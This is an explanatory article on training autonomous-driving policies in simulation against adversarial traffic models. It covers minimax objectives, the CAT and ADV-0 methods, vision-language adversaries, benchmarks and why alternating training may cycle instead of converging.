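# Minimax co-training of autonomous driving agents with learned adversarial traffic

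## The driving task as a game between a driver and its traffic

Minimax co-training teaches an autonomous vehicle to drive in simulation by training two systems in the same traffic. The *driver* is the driving policy that engineers want to put on the road (papers also call it the ego agent, the protagonist or the defender). The *adversary* controls something in the driver's surroundings, usually another car, and earns reward when the driver does badly. Because the two train together, the traffic keeps shifting toward whatever the driver currently handles worst. The word "minimax" comes from game theory and refers to the driver maximising a score that the adversary minimises.

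Training against adversarial traffic is useful because dangerous encounters are rare. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes real driving data as highly imbalanced, since vehicles mostly go straight at constant speed. According to the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), a fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash. A policy that learns from driving logs therefore gets almost no practice at handling dangerous encounters.

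Collecting more logs helps less than one might hope because dangerous moments are rare, as Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network improves by following a gradient, which is an estimate, averaged over a batch of experience, of how to change the network's parameters to raise the score. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the samples contains danger, and that the uneventful samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. If single gradients are about as large in uneventful samples as in dangerous ones (plausible early in training, when the network is close to random), the ordinary estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that keeps only the dangerous samples. When ρ is one in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. The problem gets worse as the driver improves, because a safer driver produces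 fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

An adversary serves to raise ρ, but it should not do so through crashes alone. The 2022 preprint points out that the data must also contain near misses, in which the vehicle avoids a crash, because the gradient depends on comparing penalties with rewards.

### One left turn

In an unprotected left turn, the driver must cross the path of oncoming cars with no green arrow to hold them back. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which divides the drive into short time steps. *CAT* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023), a paper on closed-loop adversarial training, gives a concrete version.

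The *state* is the situation at one step. In their set-up it consists of the car's speed, heading and steering, the distance and direction to the next two checkpoints on its route, and 72 simulated laser readings of anything within 50 metres. The oncoming car appears only as a few shorter laser readings. The *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The *reward* is a number given after every step. It equals the progress along the lane since the previous step, minus 1 for hitting a vehicle and minus 10 for leaving the road.

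Zhang and colleagues assume in their derivation that a collision ends the episode. A driver that crashes in the junction therefore forfeits all the metres beyond it, which is a larger loss than the crash penalty of one metre of progress.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99 per step. At ten steps a second, a two-second wait at the junction multiplies all later rewards by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Waiting therefore reduces the return, but much less than crashing does.

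### The objective

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a training method named ADV-0, writes the game in the form that most of this literature shares:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\; J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi),\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the driver's policy and θ the parameters of its network. The sum is the return, where R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and T is the last step. 𝔼 is the average over everything random in the episode. The adversary's parameters ψ affect the return through 𝒫, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the driver's action. Other cars are part of the driver's environment, so changing their behavior changes that rule. The inner "min" selects the traffic that gives a particular driver the lowest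 expected return, and the outer "max" selects the driver for which that lowest value is highest.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing Ψ, the *feasible set* of things the adversary may do. Without a limit, the oncoming car could jump across the centre line at any speed, and every driver would crash and score the same under the objective. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the work from which this approach descends, that an unreasonably strong adversary can always block the task. Their adversary applies forces to simulated robots, up to a set maximum. For driving, the ADV-0 paper requires physically plausible behaviour, while Zhang and colleagues require traffic in line with the realistic distribution. The choice of limit largely determines what the driver practises, because an adversary tends to act at the edge of whatever set it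 is given. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer observed that the adversary's best output is almost always the largest permitted disturbance.

The formula describes a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The adversary therefore gains from any loss of return, including when the driver stalls at the junction and never turns. In practice, many adversaries aim only to cause collisions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising the return if the driver always keeps moving toward its destination and a crash ends the episode. A hesitant driver breaks the first condition. The ADV-0 paper makes this mismatch between causing collisions and minimising return one of its main criticisms of earlier work. Its own adversary targets the full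 return and finds cases where the driver stalls or leaves its route without a collision.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A toy version of the left turn is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the driver and the oncoming car each commit to one move at the same instant, and the driver's return is as follows (the numbers are invented, but roughly follow the reward above for a 50-metre route, with short and long waits at the junction):

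| | Oncoming car speeds up | Oncoming car dawdles |
|---|---|---|
| Driver turns at once | 10 (crash) | 50 |
| Driver waits | 40 | 20 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The adversary's best response is to speed up if the driver always turns at once, and to drive slowly and hold up the junction if the driver always waits. No pair of fixed moves is stable here, since one side always gains by switching.

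A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this table, both players must randomize. The driver turns at once a third of the time, and the adversary speeds up half the time. The driver then averages 30, the *value* of the game, and this average stays the same if either player changes alone. *Exploitability* measures how far a fixed driver falls below the value against a best-responding adversary. A driver that always turns at once gets 10, so its exploitability is 20, while one that always waits gets 20, so its exploitability is 10.

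In the toy game, randomizing also removes the advantage of committing second. If both sides must choose a fixed move, the driver can guarantee 20 when it commits first and gets 40 when the adversary does. With mixed strategies, the driver gets 30 on average in either order. Pinto and colleagues rely on the same fact for the full game, in which max-min and min-max give the same equilibrium return.

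*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates the result that an equilibrium always exists in games with finitely many states and actions. This guarantee does not carry over directly to driving, where steering angles are continuous and the players are neural networks. Finding an equilibrium is a separate problem, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) calls the search potentially prohibitive for the badly shaped objectives that deep reinforcement learning produces. In driving papers, "Nash equilibrium" usually refers to the goal of training and seldom to a property that anyone has checked in the trained driver and traffic.

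### What the adversary controls

Papers that speak of adversarial training for driving can mean quite different things by it, and the shared formula hides the difference.

The adversary most relevant here controls other vehicles, such as the oncoming car in the left turn. Zhang and colleagues let only one opponent vehicle attack in each scene, reasoning that most accidents involve two parties, and they exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

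In other work, the adversary disturbs the driver itself. Pinto and colleagues had an adversary push robots at chosen points on their bodies, and Ma and colleagues applied the idea to vehicle control. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) lists two ways to limit such an adversary. One restricts the actions available to it. The other mixes its action a′ into the driver's action a, so that the car executes (1−δ)a + δa′ with a small δ. Related work feeds the driver false laser or camera input. A driver trained in these ways may cope well with a slippery road or a bad sensor, but there is no obvious reason why it should learn when to yield to an oncoming car.

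An adversary can also choose the scenario: the map, the starting positions and the obstacles. It acts only once, before the episode starts. Much of this work comes from outside driving, from research on simulated walkers crossing increasingly difficult terrain. Some of it scores scenarios by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the driver gets.

These categories overlap in practice. CAT belongs with the methods that steer other vehicles, but in game terms it is closer to choosing a scenario, because its opponent cannot react during the episode, even when the driver brakes. The method proposes 32 possible trajectories for the opponent, compares them with the driver's last five runs in that scene, and plays back the one most likely to cause a crash.

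### The usual test bench

A large share of the experiments use MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built for reinforcement learning. Its images are not photorealistic, which lets it run faster (up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC). It can generate road maps or import recorded ones.

The recordings mostly come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which Ettinger and colleagues published over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds, more than 570 hours in all, from six American cities. They chose the scenes by searching a far larger body of driving for merges, unprotected turns and other close interactions, so such interactions are more common in the dataset than in average traffic. Zhang and colleagues use 500 of the scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and cut each to nine seconds. The first second serves as history and the adversary rewrites the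 other eight. The main alternative is nuPlan, a planning benchmark with 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found its most popular test set rather easy because a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions nearly solves it.

Something has to move the other cars. The simplest choice is *log replay*, in which each car repeats its recorded path and reacts to nothing. If the driver brakes earlier than the human in the recording did, the car behind may run into it. The common reactive choice is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration:

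$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}$$

The car's acceleration is at most a and falls as its speed v nears the desired speed v₀, with the exponent δ setting how sharply it falls. The car brakes when the gap s to the car in front shrinks below the safe gap s\*, and it steers only to follow its lane. The formula does not account for cars about to cross from the side, which are the main difficulty in a left turn.

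Two numbers then summarize a driver's performance. *Route completion* is the share of the assigned route that it finishes. *Crash rate* is the share of episodes in which it crashes into another vehicle. Both are needed because a driver that stays parked never crashes into another vehicle but completes none of its route. Some benchmarks also assign fault for crashes. Distelzweig and colleagues, who adapt nuPlan's rules, count a crash as the driver's fault if it drives into a car ahead, but not if it is hit while standing still.

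A crash rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the traffic behaved. In the toy game, the driver that always turns at once has a perfect record in traffic that always dawdles. Crash rates in the ADV-0 paper also vary with the traffic. Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of episodes under log replay, 21.7% against a rule-based attacker, 27.1% against CAT's attacker and 28.9% against ADV-0's own. Drivers trained on plain replay crashed in 20.9% of replayed episodes. Comparing that 20.9% with the 28.9% without naming the traffic makes the ADV-0 drivers look worse, although they crashed less than the replay-trained drivers in every kind of traffic the paper tested.

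The choice of traffic can also change how drivers compare. Distelzweig and colleagues scored planners out of 100 on 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes. When copies of their reinforcement-learning planner drove the other cars, it beat SMART, a network that imitates recorded driving, by 59.5 to 33.3. Under log replay, it led by only 38.8 to 37.7.

Crash rates can differ between papers even when the traffic model has the same name. Zhang and colleagues report that CAT's attack caused a crash in 71% or 86% of scenes when IDM drove the target car, depending on how many of the car's earlier runs the attack could use. The ADV-0 paper reports 43% for CAT against IDM. Both papers ran MetaDrive on Waymo scenes. With no attack, the IDM-driven car crashed in 34% of scenes in one paper and 19% in the other, so either the scenes differed in difficulty or the IDM settings did.

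## How the driver and the adversary are trained in turn

Solving the minimax objective directly would require computing the worst permitted traffic for every possible driver, which nobody can do. Engineers instead freeze either the driver or the adversary, train the other against it for a while, and then swap. Pinto and colleagues described this alternation for simulated robots in 2017. Two driving methods, CAT and ADV-0, follow the same general scheme but use an adversary closer to real traffic.

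### The basic loop

Pinto and colleagues named their algorithm RARL, for robust adversarial reinforcement learning. In the vocabulary of driving, it runs as follows:

```
start the driver and the adversary with random parameters
repeat N times:
    repeat N_driver times:              # adversary frozen
        run a batch of episodes with both players acting
        improve the driver, using the rewards r
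    repeat N_adversary times:           # driver frozen
        run a new batch of episodes with both players acting
        improve the adversary, using the rewards -r
return both players
```

Each phase is ordinary reinforcement learning. While the driver trains, the adversary's parameters stay frozen, so its behaviour is part of the environment and any standard algorithm can train the driver. The adversary then trains the same way, with the driver frozen and the sign of the reward flipped. Neither phase requires gradients through the simulator, which most simulators cannot provide.

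Training the driver and the adversary in alternation is a tractable compromise between two other approaches. Freezing the adversary permanently would be simpler, but the driver could then overfit to one set of disturbances. Solving for the equilibrium at every step would be more principled, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Alternation is not guaranteed to converge. In the toy left turn, players that moved all the way to a best response in every phase would cycle through the same strategies forever.

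Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starts on each of five tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. On four of the tasks, the policies trained with RARL earned a higher average reward than policies trained alone, even with no adversary at test time. On the fifth, balancing a pole, the two groups did about equally well.

Those adversaries had an easier task than an adversarial car does, because they chose only two to six numbers per step. An adversarial car needs a whole path that a human might plausibly drive. Over eight seconds at ten steps a second, that means 80 positions and headings that fit together. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, reports that a standard reinforcement learning adversary failed to converge in preliminary experiments when it had to learn such trajectories from scratch.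 CAT and ADV-0 therefore both start from a network that can already predict how people drive.

### CAT: selecting from predicted trajectories

CAT does not train an adversary at all. Zhang and colleagues took DenseTNT, an existing motion predictor, and used it as their traffic prior. It supplies the 32 candidate trajectories for the attacking car, each with a probability. CAT then looks for the trajectory that would be most likely if one already knew that a crash was going to happen. Bayes' rule breaks this into parts:

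$$P(Y^{\text{driver}},Y^{\text{car}}\mid\text{crash},X)\;\propto\;P(Y^{\text{car}}\mid X)\;P(Y^{\text{driver}}\mid Y^{\text{car}},X)\;P(\text{crash}\mid Y^{\text{driver}},Y^{\text{car}})$$

X is the map and the first second of traffic, and each Y is a trajectory over the next eight seconds. The left side is hopeless to estimate directly because crashes are so rare in the data. Everything on the right can be approximated:

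- DenseTNT supplies P(Y^car | X), the probability that a human would drive the attacking car that way.
- For P(Y^driver | Y^car, X), an off-the-shelf predictor would give the path of a competent human, and a half-trained driver does not drive like one. CAT instead stores the driver's last five runs in the scene, with the probability that the policy assigned to each.
- For the chance of a crash, CAT compares the outlines of the two vehicles step by step. The value is 0 if they never overlap and 0.99^k if they first overlap at step k. The discount reflects the growing uncertainty of predictions further ahead.

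CAT multiplies these numbers, sums the results over the stored runs and plays back the candidate with the highest total. In an invented example, the oncoming car in the left turn has two candidates, and five stored runs count equally. A fast but ordinary approach has prior probability 0.30 and hits one stored run, at step 20. A swerve over the centre line has prior probability 0.05 and hits all five, at step 40. The approach scores 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.049 and the swerve scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.033, so CAT plays the approach. Once the driver has learned to wait for the approaching car and the run with the old crash is no longer stored, the approach scores zero and CAT plays the swerve.

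CAT simplifies the problem by using stored runs from earlier encounters, in which the driver met other trajectories. The driver's path should depend on the candidate trajectory, since a driver reacts to the car it meets. CAT in effect assumes that the driver will drive much as it did recently, whatever the other car does.

Re-selecting the traffic during training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an open-loop version, which picked every attack before training began and aimed it at the recorded human's path. On unseen scenes under log replay, drivers trained with CAT crashed in 13.4% of episodes, against 17.2% for the open-loop version and 19.9% for training on plain replay. Under CAT's own attack, the rates were 28%, 37% and 43% respectively, although that test favours drivers that trained against the same attacker. Re-selection takes about 3.3 seconds per scene, which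 is fast enough to repeat during training. STRIVE, an earlier method that optimizes each scene by gradient, needed about two and a half minutes.

CAT never updates the predictor's parameters, so the traffic can adapt to the driver only by choosing a different one of the same 32 proposals. A driver that can handle all of them has nothing left to learn in that scene, even if some rarer manoeuvre would still defeat it. The adversary's objective, causing collisions, is also fixed.

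### The best adversary under a traffic prior

ADV-0 changes both. Its adversary is a copy of DenseTNT that keeps learning, while a frozen copy serves as the traffic prior. Its goal is to lower the driver's return without straying too far from that prior. Write p(Y) for the prior probability of trajectory Y, q(Y) for the adversary's probability, and J(Y) for the driver's expected return when the other car follows Y. The adversary then maximizes

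$$\sum_Y q(Y)\,[-J(Y)]\;-\;\tau\sum_Y q(Y)\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}$$

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of q from p, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The *temperature* τ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Moving everything under one sum turns the objective into

$$-\tau\sum_Y q(Y)\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}}$$

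The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

$$q^{*}(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(Y)\;e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

In terms of q\*, the objective is −τ KL(q‖q\*) + τ log Z, where Z does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and q\* match. The best adversary is therefore q\*, the traffic prior reweighted by how badly the driver does.

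An invented example with three outcomes shows what the temperature does. The oncoming car usually approaches normally (prior 0.90, driver's return 50), sometimes speeds up and makes the driver wait (0.09, return 20), and rarely cuts the corner and hits the driver (0.01, return 0). At temperature 10, the weights before division are 0.90 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0061, 0.09 × e⁻² ≈ 0.0122 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0282, gives the middle row of the table.

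| Traffic | Normal approach | Speeds up | Cuts the corner | Driver's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 46.8 |
| Temperature 100 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 45.7 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 19.4 |
| Temperature 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

At temperature 100, the penalty for departing from the prior is so large that the adversary's distribution almost matches the prior, and at 1 it is so small that nearly all the probability falls on the crash. At 10, the mixture gives the adversary its highest score, −35.7. Staying with the prior scores −46.8, because the driver averages 46.8 and there is no divergence penalty. Always cutting the corner reduces the driver's average to 0 but incurs a penalty of 10 × ln 100 ≈ 46.1, so it scores about −46.1.

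The formula also weighs a manoeuvre's rarity against the harm it does. A manoeuvre ten times rarer than another gets the same weight if it lowers the driver's return by 2.3τ more than the other does, which is 23 points at temperature τ = 10. A manoeuvre with zero prior probability never appears, however much harm it would do.

### Estimating the return from cached drives

The formula requires J for every candidate, and simulating all 32 in each scene would take too long, so the ADV-0 paper estimates J with a proxy. Like CAT, ADV-0 keeps the driver's five latest trajectories in each scene. In a new scene, the driver first drives once against log replay. The proxy lays a candidate over each cached trajectory and adds up a simplified reward of 1 per metre of progress, plus 10 for finishing, minus 10 for crashing or leaving the road. It stops counting when the driver finishes, crashes or leaves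 the road, then averages the totals over the cached trajectories. Suppose a candidate would hit the driver after 20 metres in three of the five trajectories, while in the other two the driver covers 50 metres without any of these events. The estimate is then (3 × (20 − 10) + 2 × 50)/5 = 26.

The proxy was tested at four points in each of five training runs. Each time, all 32 candidates in each of 20 unseen scenes were simulated against the current driver, for a total of 12,800 drives. The Spearman correlation between estimated and simulated returns, which compares only rankings, was 0.77. When two candidates' true returns differed by more than 5 points, the proxy ordered them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the worst candidate for the driver 61% of the time. The driver's average return was 29.9 with the proxy's choices, compared with 27.6 for always choosing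 the worst candidate. A neural network trained to predict returns did slightly worse than the proxy's handful of geometric rules, with a correlation of 0.71.

The proxy mainly has to rank candidates correctly, because ADV-0 learns from comparisons between them. Drivers trained against an adversary that learned from full simulated returns crashed in 23.7% of test episodes on average, only slightly below the 24.0% with the proxy.

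### Why the whole return and not only collisions

A driver trained against an adversary rewarded only for crashes may learn to avoid one kind of crash and stay weak elsewhere. The ADV-0 paper adds that such an adversary can become so aggressive that it overwhelms the driver and destabilizes training.

In the same simulated drives, attacks chosen for collisions alone caused more crashes than attacks chosen using the proxy (57% of episodes against 51%) but did less harm overall, leaving the driver with an average return of 34.6 instead of 29.9. The difference came from failures without a collision, which occurred in 8% of episodes under the collision-only attacks and 21% under the proxy's. Drivers trained against an adversary that learned from a collision-only score also crashed more often, in 27.0% of test episodes against 24.0% with the full proxy. This is a reason to train the adversary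 on other failures too, even when the only goal is to reduce crashes.

The proxy does not measure the whole return directly, though. A cached trajectory does not react to the other car, so its progress and road departures stay the same unless the candidate hits the cached driver. All candidates that miss therefore get the same score. Unlike a plain collision count, the proxy also includes how much of the route the driver loses, which favours early attacks. Presumably, a car that blocks the junction early often leaves a reacting driver stuck there without a crash, which would explain the 21%.

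### Updating the generator and then the driver

With the estimates in hand, the complete loop of ADV-0 looks like this:

```
adversary <- pretrained traffic model
prior     <- frozen copy of the same model
repeat for up to one million driving steps:
    after every 5 driver updates:             # driver frozen
        for each scene in a batch of 32:
            generate 32 candidate trajectories
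            estimate the driver's return for each one
            form pairs, preferring the lower return
        update the adversary on the pairs
    choose a scene and generate 32 candidates # adversary frozen
    draw one of them, favouring low estimated returns
    drive against it and cache the driver's trajectory
    update the driver when enough data is ready
```

The draw gives candidate k a probability proportional to exp(−Ĵₖ/τ), where Ĵₖ is its estimated return, and leaves out the prior. This is correct if the generator samples its candidates at random from the prior, because likely manoeuvres then already appear more often. But the paper's settings, which include a filter against near-duplicates, suggest that the 32 candidates are a spread of distinct options, in which case the prior should be included. In the three-outcome example at temperature 10, leaving it out would raise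 the probability of the crash from 0.35 to 0.88. The paper describes the step as approximate resampling, not exact sampling from q\*.

The designers chose a sampling temperature of 0.1 after testing a range of values. If the estimated returns are not rescaled, a candidate that lowers the driver's return by one point more than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, so sampling effectively picks the worst candidate for the driver.

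Sampling can only find attacks that the generator already proposes. Reinforcement learning on the objective above could change what the generator proposes, but according to the paper it is too unstable, because the gradients are noisy and the adversary tends to collapse onto a few attacks. The paper instead uses *direct preference optimization*, a method from language model training that learns from pairs of outputs in which one is preferred, here the one that is worse for the driver. The two outputs must differ by more than 5 points in estimated return, so that noise in the estimate does not determine which is preferred, and by more than 2 metres in space, so that they are different manoeuvres.

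Taking logarithms in the formula for q\* shows why pairs are enough:

$$-J(Y)=\tau\log\frac{q^{*}(Y)}{p(Y)}+\tau\log Z$$

Z is a sum over every possible trajectory and nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all trajectories in a scene. Subtracting the equation for one trajectory from the equation for another removes it. The adversary therefore adjusts its own probabilities q to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{q(Y_w)}{p(Y_w)}-\log\frac{q(Y_l)}{p(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

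averaged over the pairs. Y_w is the preferred trajectory, Y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each update makes the more harmful trajectory likelier relative to the prior and the less harmful one less likely.

This recovers q\* exactly only if the labels are random, with the more harmful trajectory preferred more often when the gap in return is larger. ADV-0 always prefers the trajectory with the lower estimated return. Because its labels are deterministic, the loss keeps falling as the adversary makes the preferred trajectory more likely relative to the other. The small learning rate and short training blocks are probably a large part of what keeps the adversary near the prior.

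Training the driver is simpler. The driver encounters the chosen trajectory in the simulator and learns from its normal reward, using whatever reinforcement learning algorithm the user prefers (the paper tests six). Some algorithms learn only from fresh data and discard each batch after use. Others keep a memory of past driving, which includes encounters with older versions of the adversary. The paper limits the size of this memory so that most of it stays recent, and suggests that the variety from the remaining older data helps reduce overfitting.

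Refreshing the labels matters a great deal. One comparison trained drivers with the algorithm TD3 and averaged over five random seeds. Drivers crashed in 37.8% of test episodes when the preference pairs were built once, against the untrained driver, and the generator stayed fixed from then on. This was worse than training on plain replay (34.4%). Sampling harmful trajectories without updating the generator gave 31.4%, and the full alternation gave 25.5%. An adversary specialized in a beginner's weaknesses is apparently poor training for the driver once it has improved. Updating the adversary adds some computing time. A full run took 5.9 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 4.0 for CAT.

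The paper also proves that an idealized version of this alternating training converges to an equilibrium. The proof assumes exact updates and includes the penalty for departing from the prior in the driver's objective, whereas the implemented driver maximizes its return without that term.

### A vision-language model as the adversary

Both CAT and ADV-0 depend on a predictor trained on driving logs, which contain few dangerous manoeuvres. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a vision-language model (a large network trained on images and text) as the adversary, hoping that its broader knowledge will produce more varied attacks. The model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they do not train further.

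The model edits existing trajectories. A rule selects the car closest to the driver within a set zone and assigns it a manoeuvre that fits its position. A car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, a car in the next lane cuts in, and an oncoming car drifts over the line or makes a U-turn. A formula then produces an ordinary trajectory by extrapolating the car's current speed and rate of turning and blending the result with the waypoints of its lane. The model receives this trajectory and a top-down description of the scene, assesses the risk, and rewrites the trajectory to be harder for the driver. Chen and colleagues settled on editing because the trajectories the model wrote from scratch were not challenging enough.

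A car may not be able to drive the edited path, so three more steps follow. First, the method fits a smooth curve through the points. It then blends that curve with the ordinary trajectory, whose weight starts high and falls along an S-shaped curve, so that the car does not jump sideways when the attack begins. Finally, a controller that accounts for how the vehicle moves steers it along the blended path. The driver trains alternately on edited and normal scenes.

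VILTA is a looser kind of co-training than ADV-0 because only the driver learns. The language model receives no reward, and its parameters stay fixed. It receives the current scene but no record of the driver's past failures. In Chen and colleagues' objective, the driver maximizes its return over both kinds of scene, with no inner minimization.

VILTA was compared with CAT in CARLA, another driving simulator. Drivers were trained in one virtual town and tested in that town and two others. In challenging traffic, drivers trained with VILTA crashed in 13%, 50% and 40% of episodes in the three towns, and drivers trained with CAT crashed in 50%, 73% and 47%. In normal traffic, the rates were 13%, 27% and 23% for VILTA and 33%, 30% and 23% for CAT. Each figure comes from only three random seeds, with standard deviations of up to 15 percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.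 CAT did better on collisions per kilometre in normal traffic in the third town, with 0.75 against VILTA's 11.

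## Whether alternating training settles down

Pinto and colleagues describe repeating their two phases until convergence, but nothing in the loop forces the driver and the adversary to stop changing. Each time one player updates, the other faces a different learning problem. For example, a driver may have learned that braking early avoids a crash. After the adversary's next update, braking early may cause one, and the driver's estimates of the value of its actions are out of date. Researchers call such a problem *non-stationary*, and the standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning do not cover it.

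### Best responses that go in circles

A small invented game shows what can go wrong. On a busy motorway, the driver must either brake early or hold its speed, before it can tell what the traffic will do. The adversary either has a car cut in ahead or has one close in fast from behind. Braking early is right only against the cut-in, and holding speed is right only against the car behind. The driver's return is:

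| | Car cuts in | Car closes from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes early | +1 | −1 |
| Driver holds speed | −1 | +1 |

Suppose each phase of training runs all the way to a best response:

| Update | Driver | Adversary | Driver's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | brakes early | cuts in | +1 |
| 1 (adversary) | brakes early | closes from behind | −1 |
| 2 (driver) | holds speed | closes from behind | +1 |
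| 3 (adversary) | holds speed | cuts in | −1 |
| 4 (driver) | brakes early | cuts in | +1 |

After four updates, both players are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Each update raises the score of the player being updated by 2, so an engineer who looked only at the driver's phases would see steady improvement. Yet after 400 updates, the driver is no better than it was at the start.

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move half the time. The driver then averages 0 whatever the adversary does, while a driver that always makes the same move gets −1 if the adversary plays its best response.

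*Fictitious play*, a 1951 method, finds this equilibrium. Each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Suppose both players in the motorway game do this, choosing simultaneously each round and repeating their last move when two moves look equally good. If the driver starts by braking and the adversary by cutting in, the driver brakes in 3 of the first 13 rounds (23%), 55 of the first 91 (60%) and 4,851 of the first 9,901 (49%). A driver that braked at random with these probabilities would lose 0.54, 0.21 and 0.02 per encounter, respectively, to a best-responding adversary.

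Only the averages settle, however, while the moves keep switching in longer and longer runs. Around round 10,000, the driver makes the same move about 400 times in a row. An engineer who stops training then and keeps the latest driver gets one that always brakes or never does. To benefit from the averaging, the engineer has to keep many past drivers and draw one at random for each trip, or train another network to imitate the mixture. More modern methods have the same problem. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) points to a family of learning algorithms whose average payoffs approach equilibrium while the players' actions cycle.

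The motorway game is harder than most driving because a real driver can often see whether the danger is ahead or behind and react to it. A single policy can then include a response to each danger.

### Small steps instead of best responses

Neural networks do not jump to a best response. They take small steps along a gradient, and one might hope that this prevents the cycling. In the motorway game, let the driver brake with probability (1+x)/2 and the adversary cut in with probability (1+y)/2. The driver's average return is then f(x,y) = xy, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

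$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.1\,x$$

If both players update at the same time, the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$(x+0.1y)^2+(y-0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The players spiral outward, and after 100 steps their distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. If they take turns, with the adversary responding to the driver's new x, the quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy stays constant. The pair then stops spiraling outward but keeps circling the equilibrium forever, taking about 63 steps per lap.

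Penalizing the adversary for departing from the traffic prior helps. Suppose the prior makes both adversary moves equally likely. For small y, the KL divergence from that prior is about y²/2, so the adversary now minimizes xy + τy²/2, and its step becomes y ← y − 0.1(x + τy). With τ = 0.5, even simultaneous updates spiral inward, by about 2% per step. In this game, τ only has to exceed the step size of 0.1 to overcome the outward drift.

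Training can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* gives the example f(θ,ω) = θ²ω² − θω, where the driver controls θ and the adversary controls ω. The equilibrium is at zero, but the gradient is also zero at every point where θω = 0.5, and training that starts with θω above 0.5 ends on that curve. There, the driver could raise its return by moving θ in either direction, but θ doesn't change because the gradient is zero. The paper adds random noise to each update, which moves the players off the curve and, in expectation, toward the equilibrium. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

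### What theory can guarantee for linear systems

The firmest results are for *linear-quadratic* games, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. A simplified lane-keeping task is an example. The car steers back toward the centre of its lane in proportion to its offset, with strength K, and a disturbance pushes it outward with strength L.

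Even here, greedily alternating the players' updates "can easily destabilize the system", as Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) observed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A driver can be stable against one adversary but not against the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that the offset is multiplied by 1 − K + L at every step. With K = 0.5 and L = 0.3, the offset shrinks by 20% per step. If the next adversary update raises L to 0.6, the offset grows by 10% per step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Data from such a run is of little use for improving the driver.

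The remedy is to update the two players differently. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a scheme in which an inner loop finds the best adversary for the current driver, and the driver then takes a single step before the inner loop runs again. This double loop has guarantees of stability and convergence, whereas naive gradient steps by both players may fail. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) analyses the same order of updates. Its algorithm needs a starting driver against which the adversary's problem already has a well-behaved solution, and an untrained network driving in traffic is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

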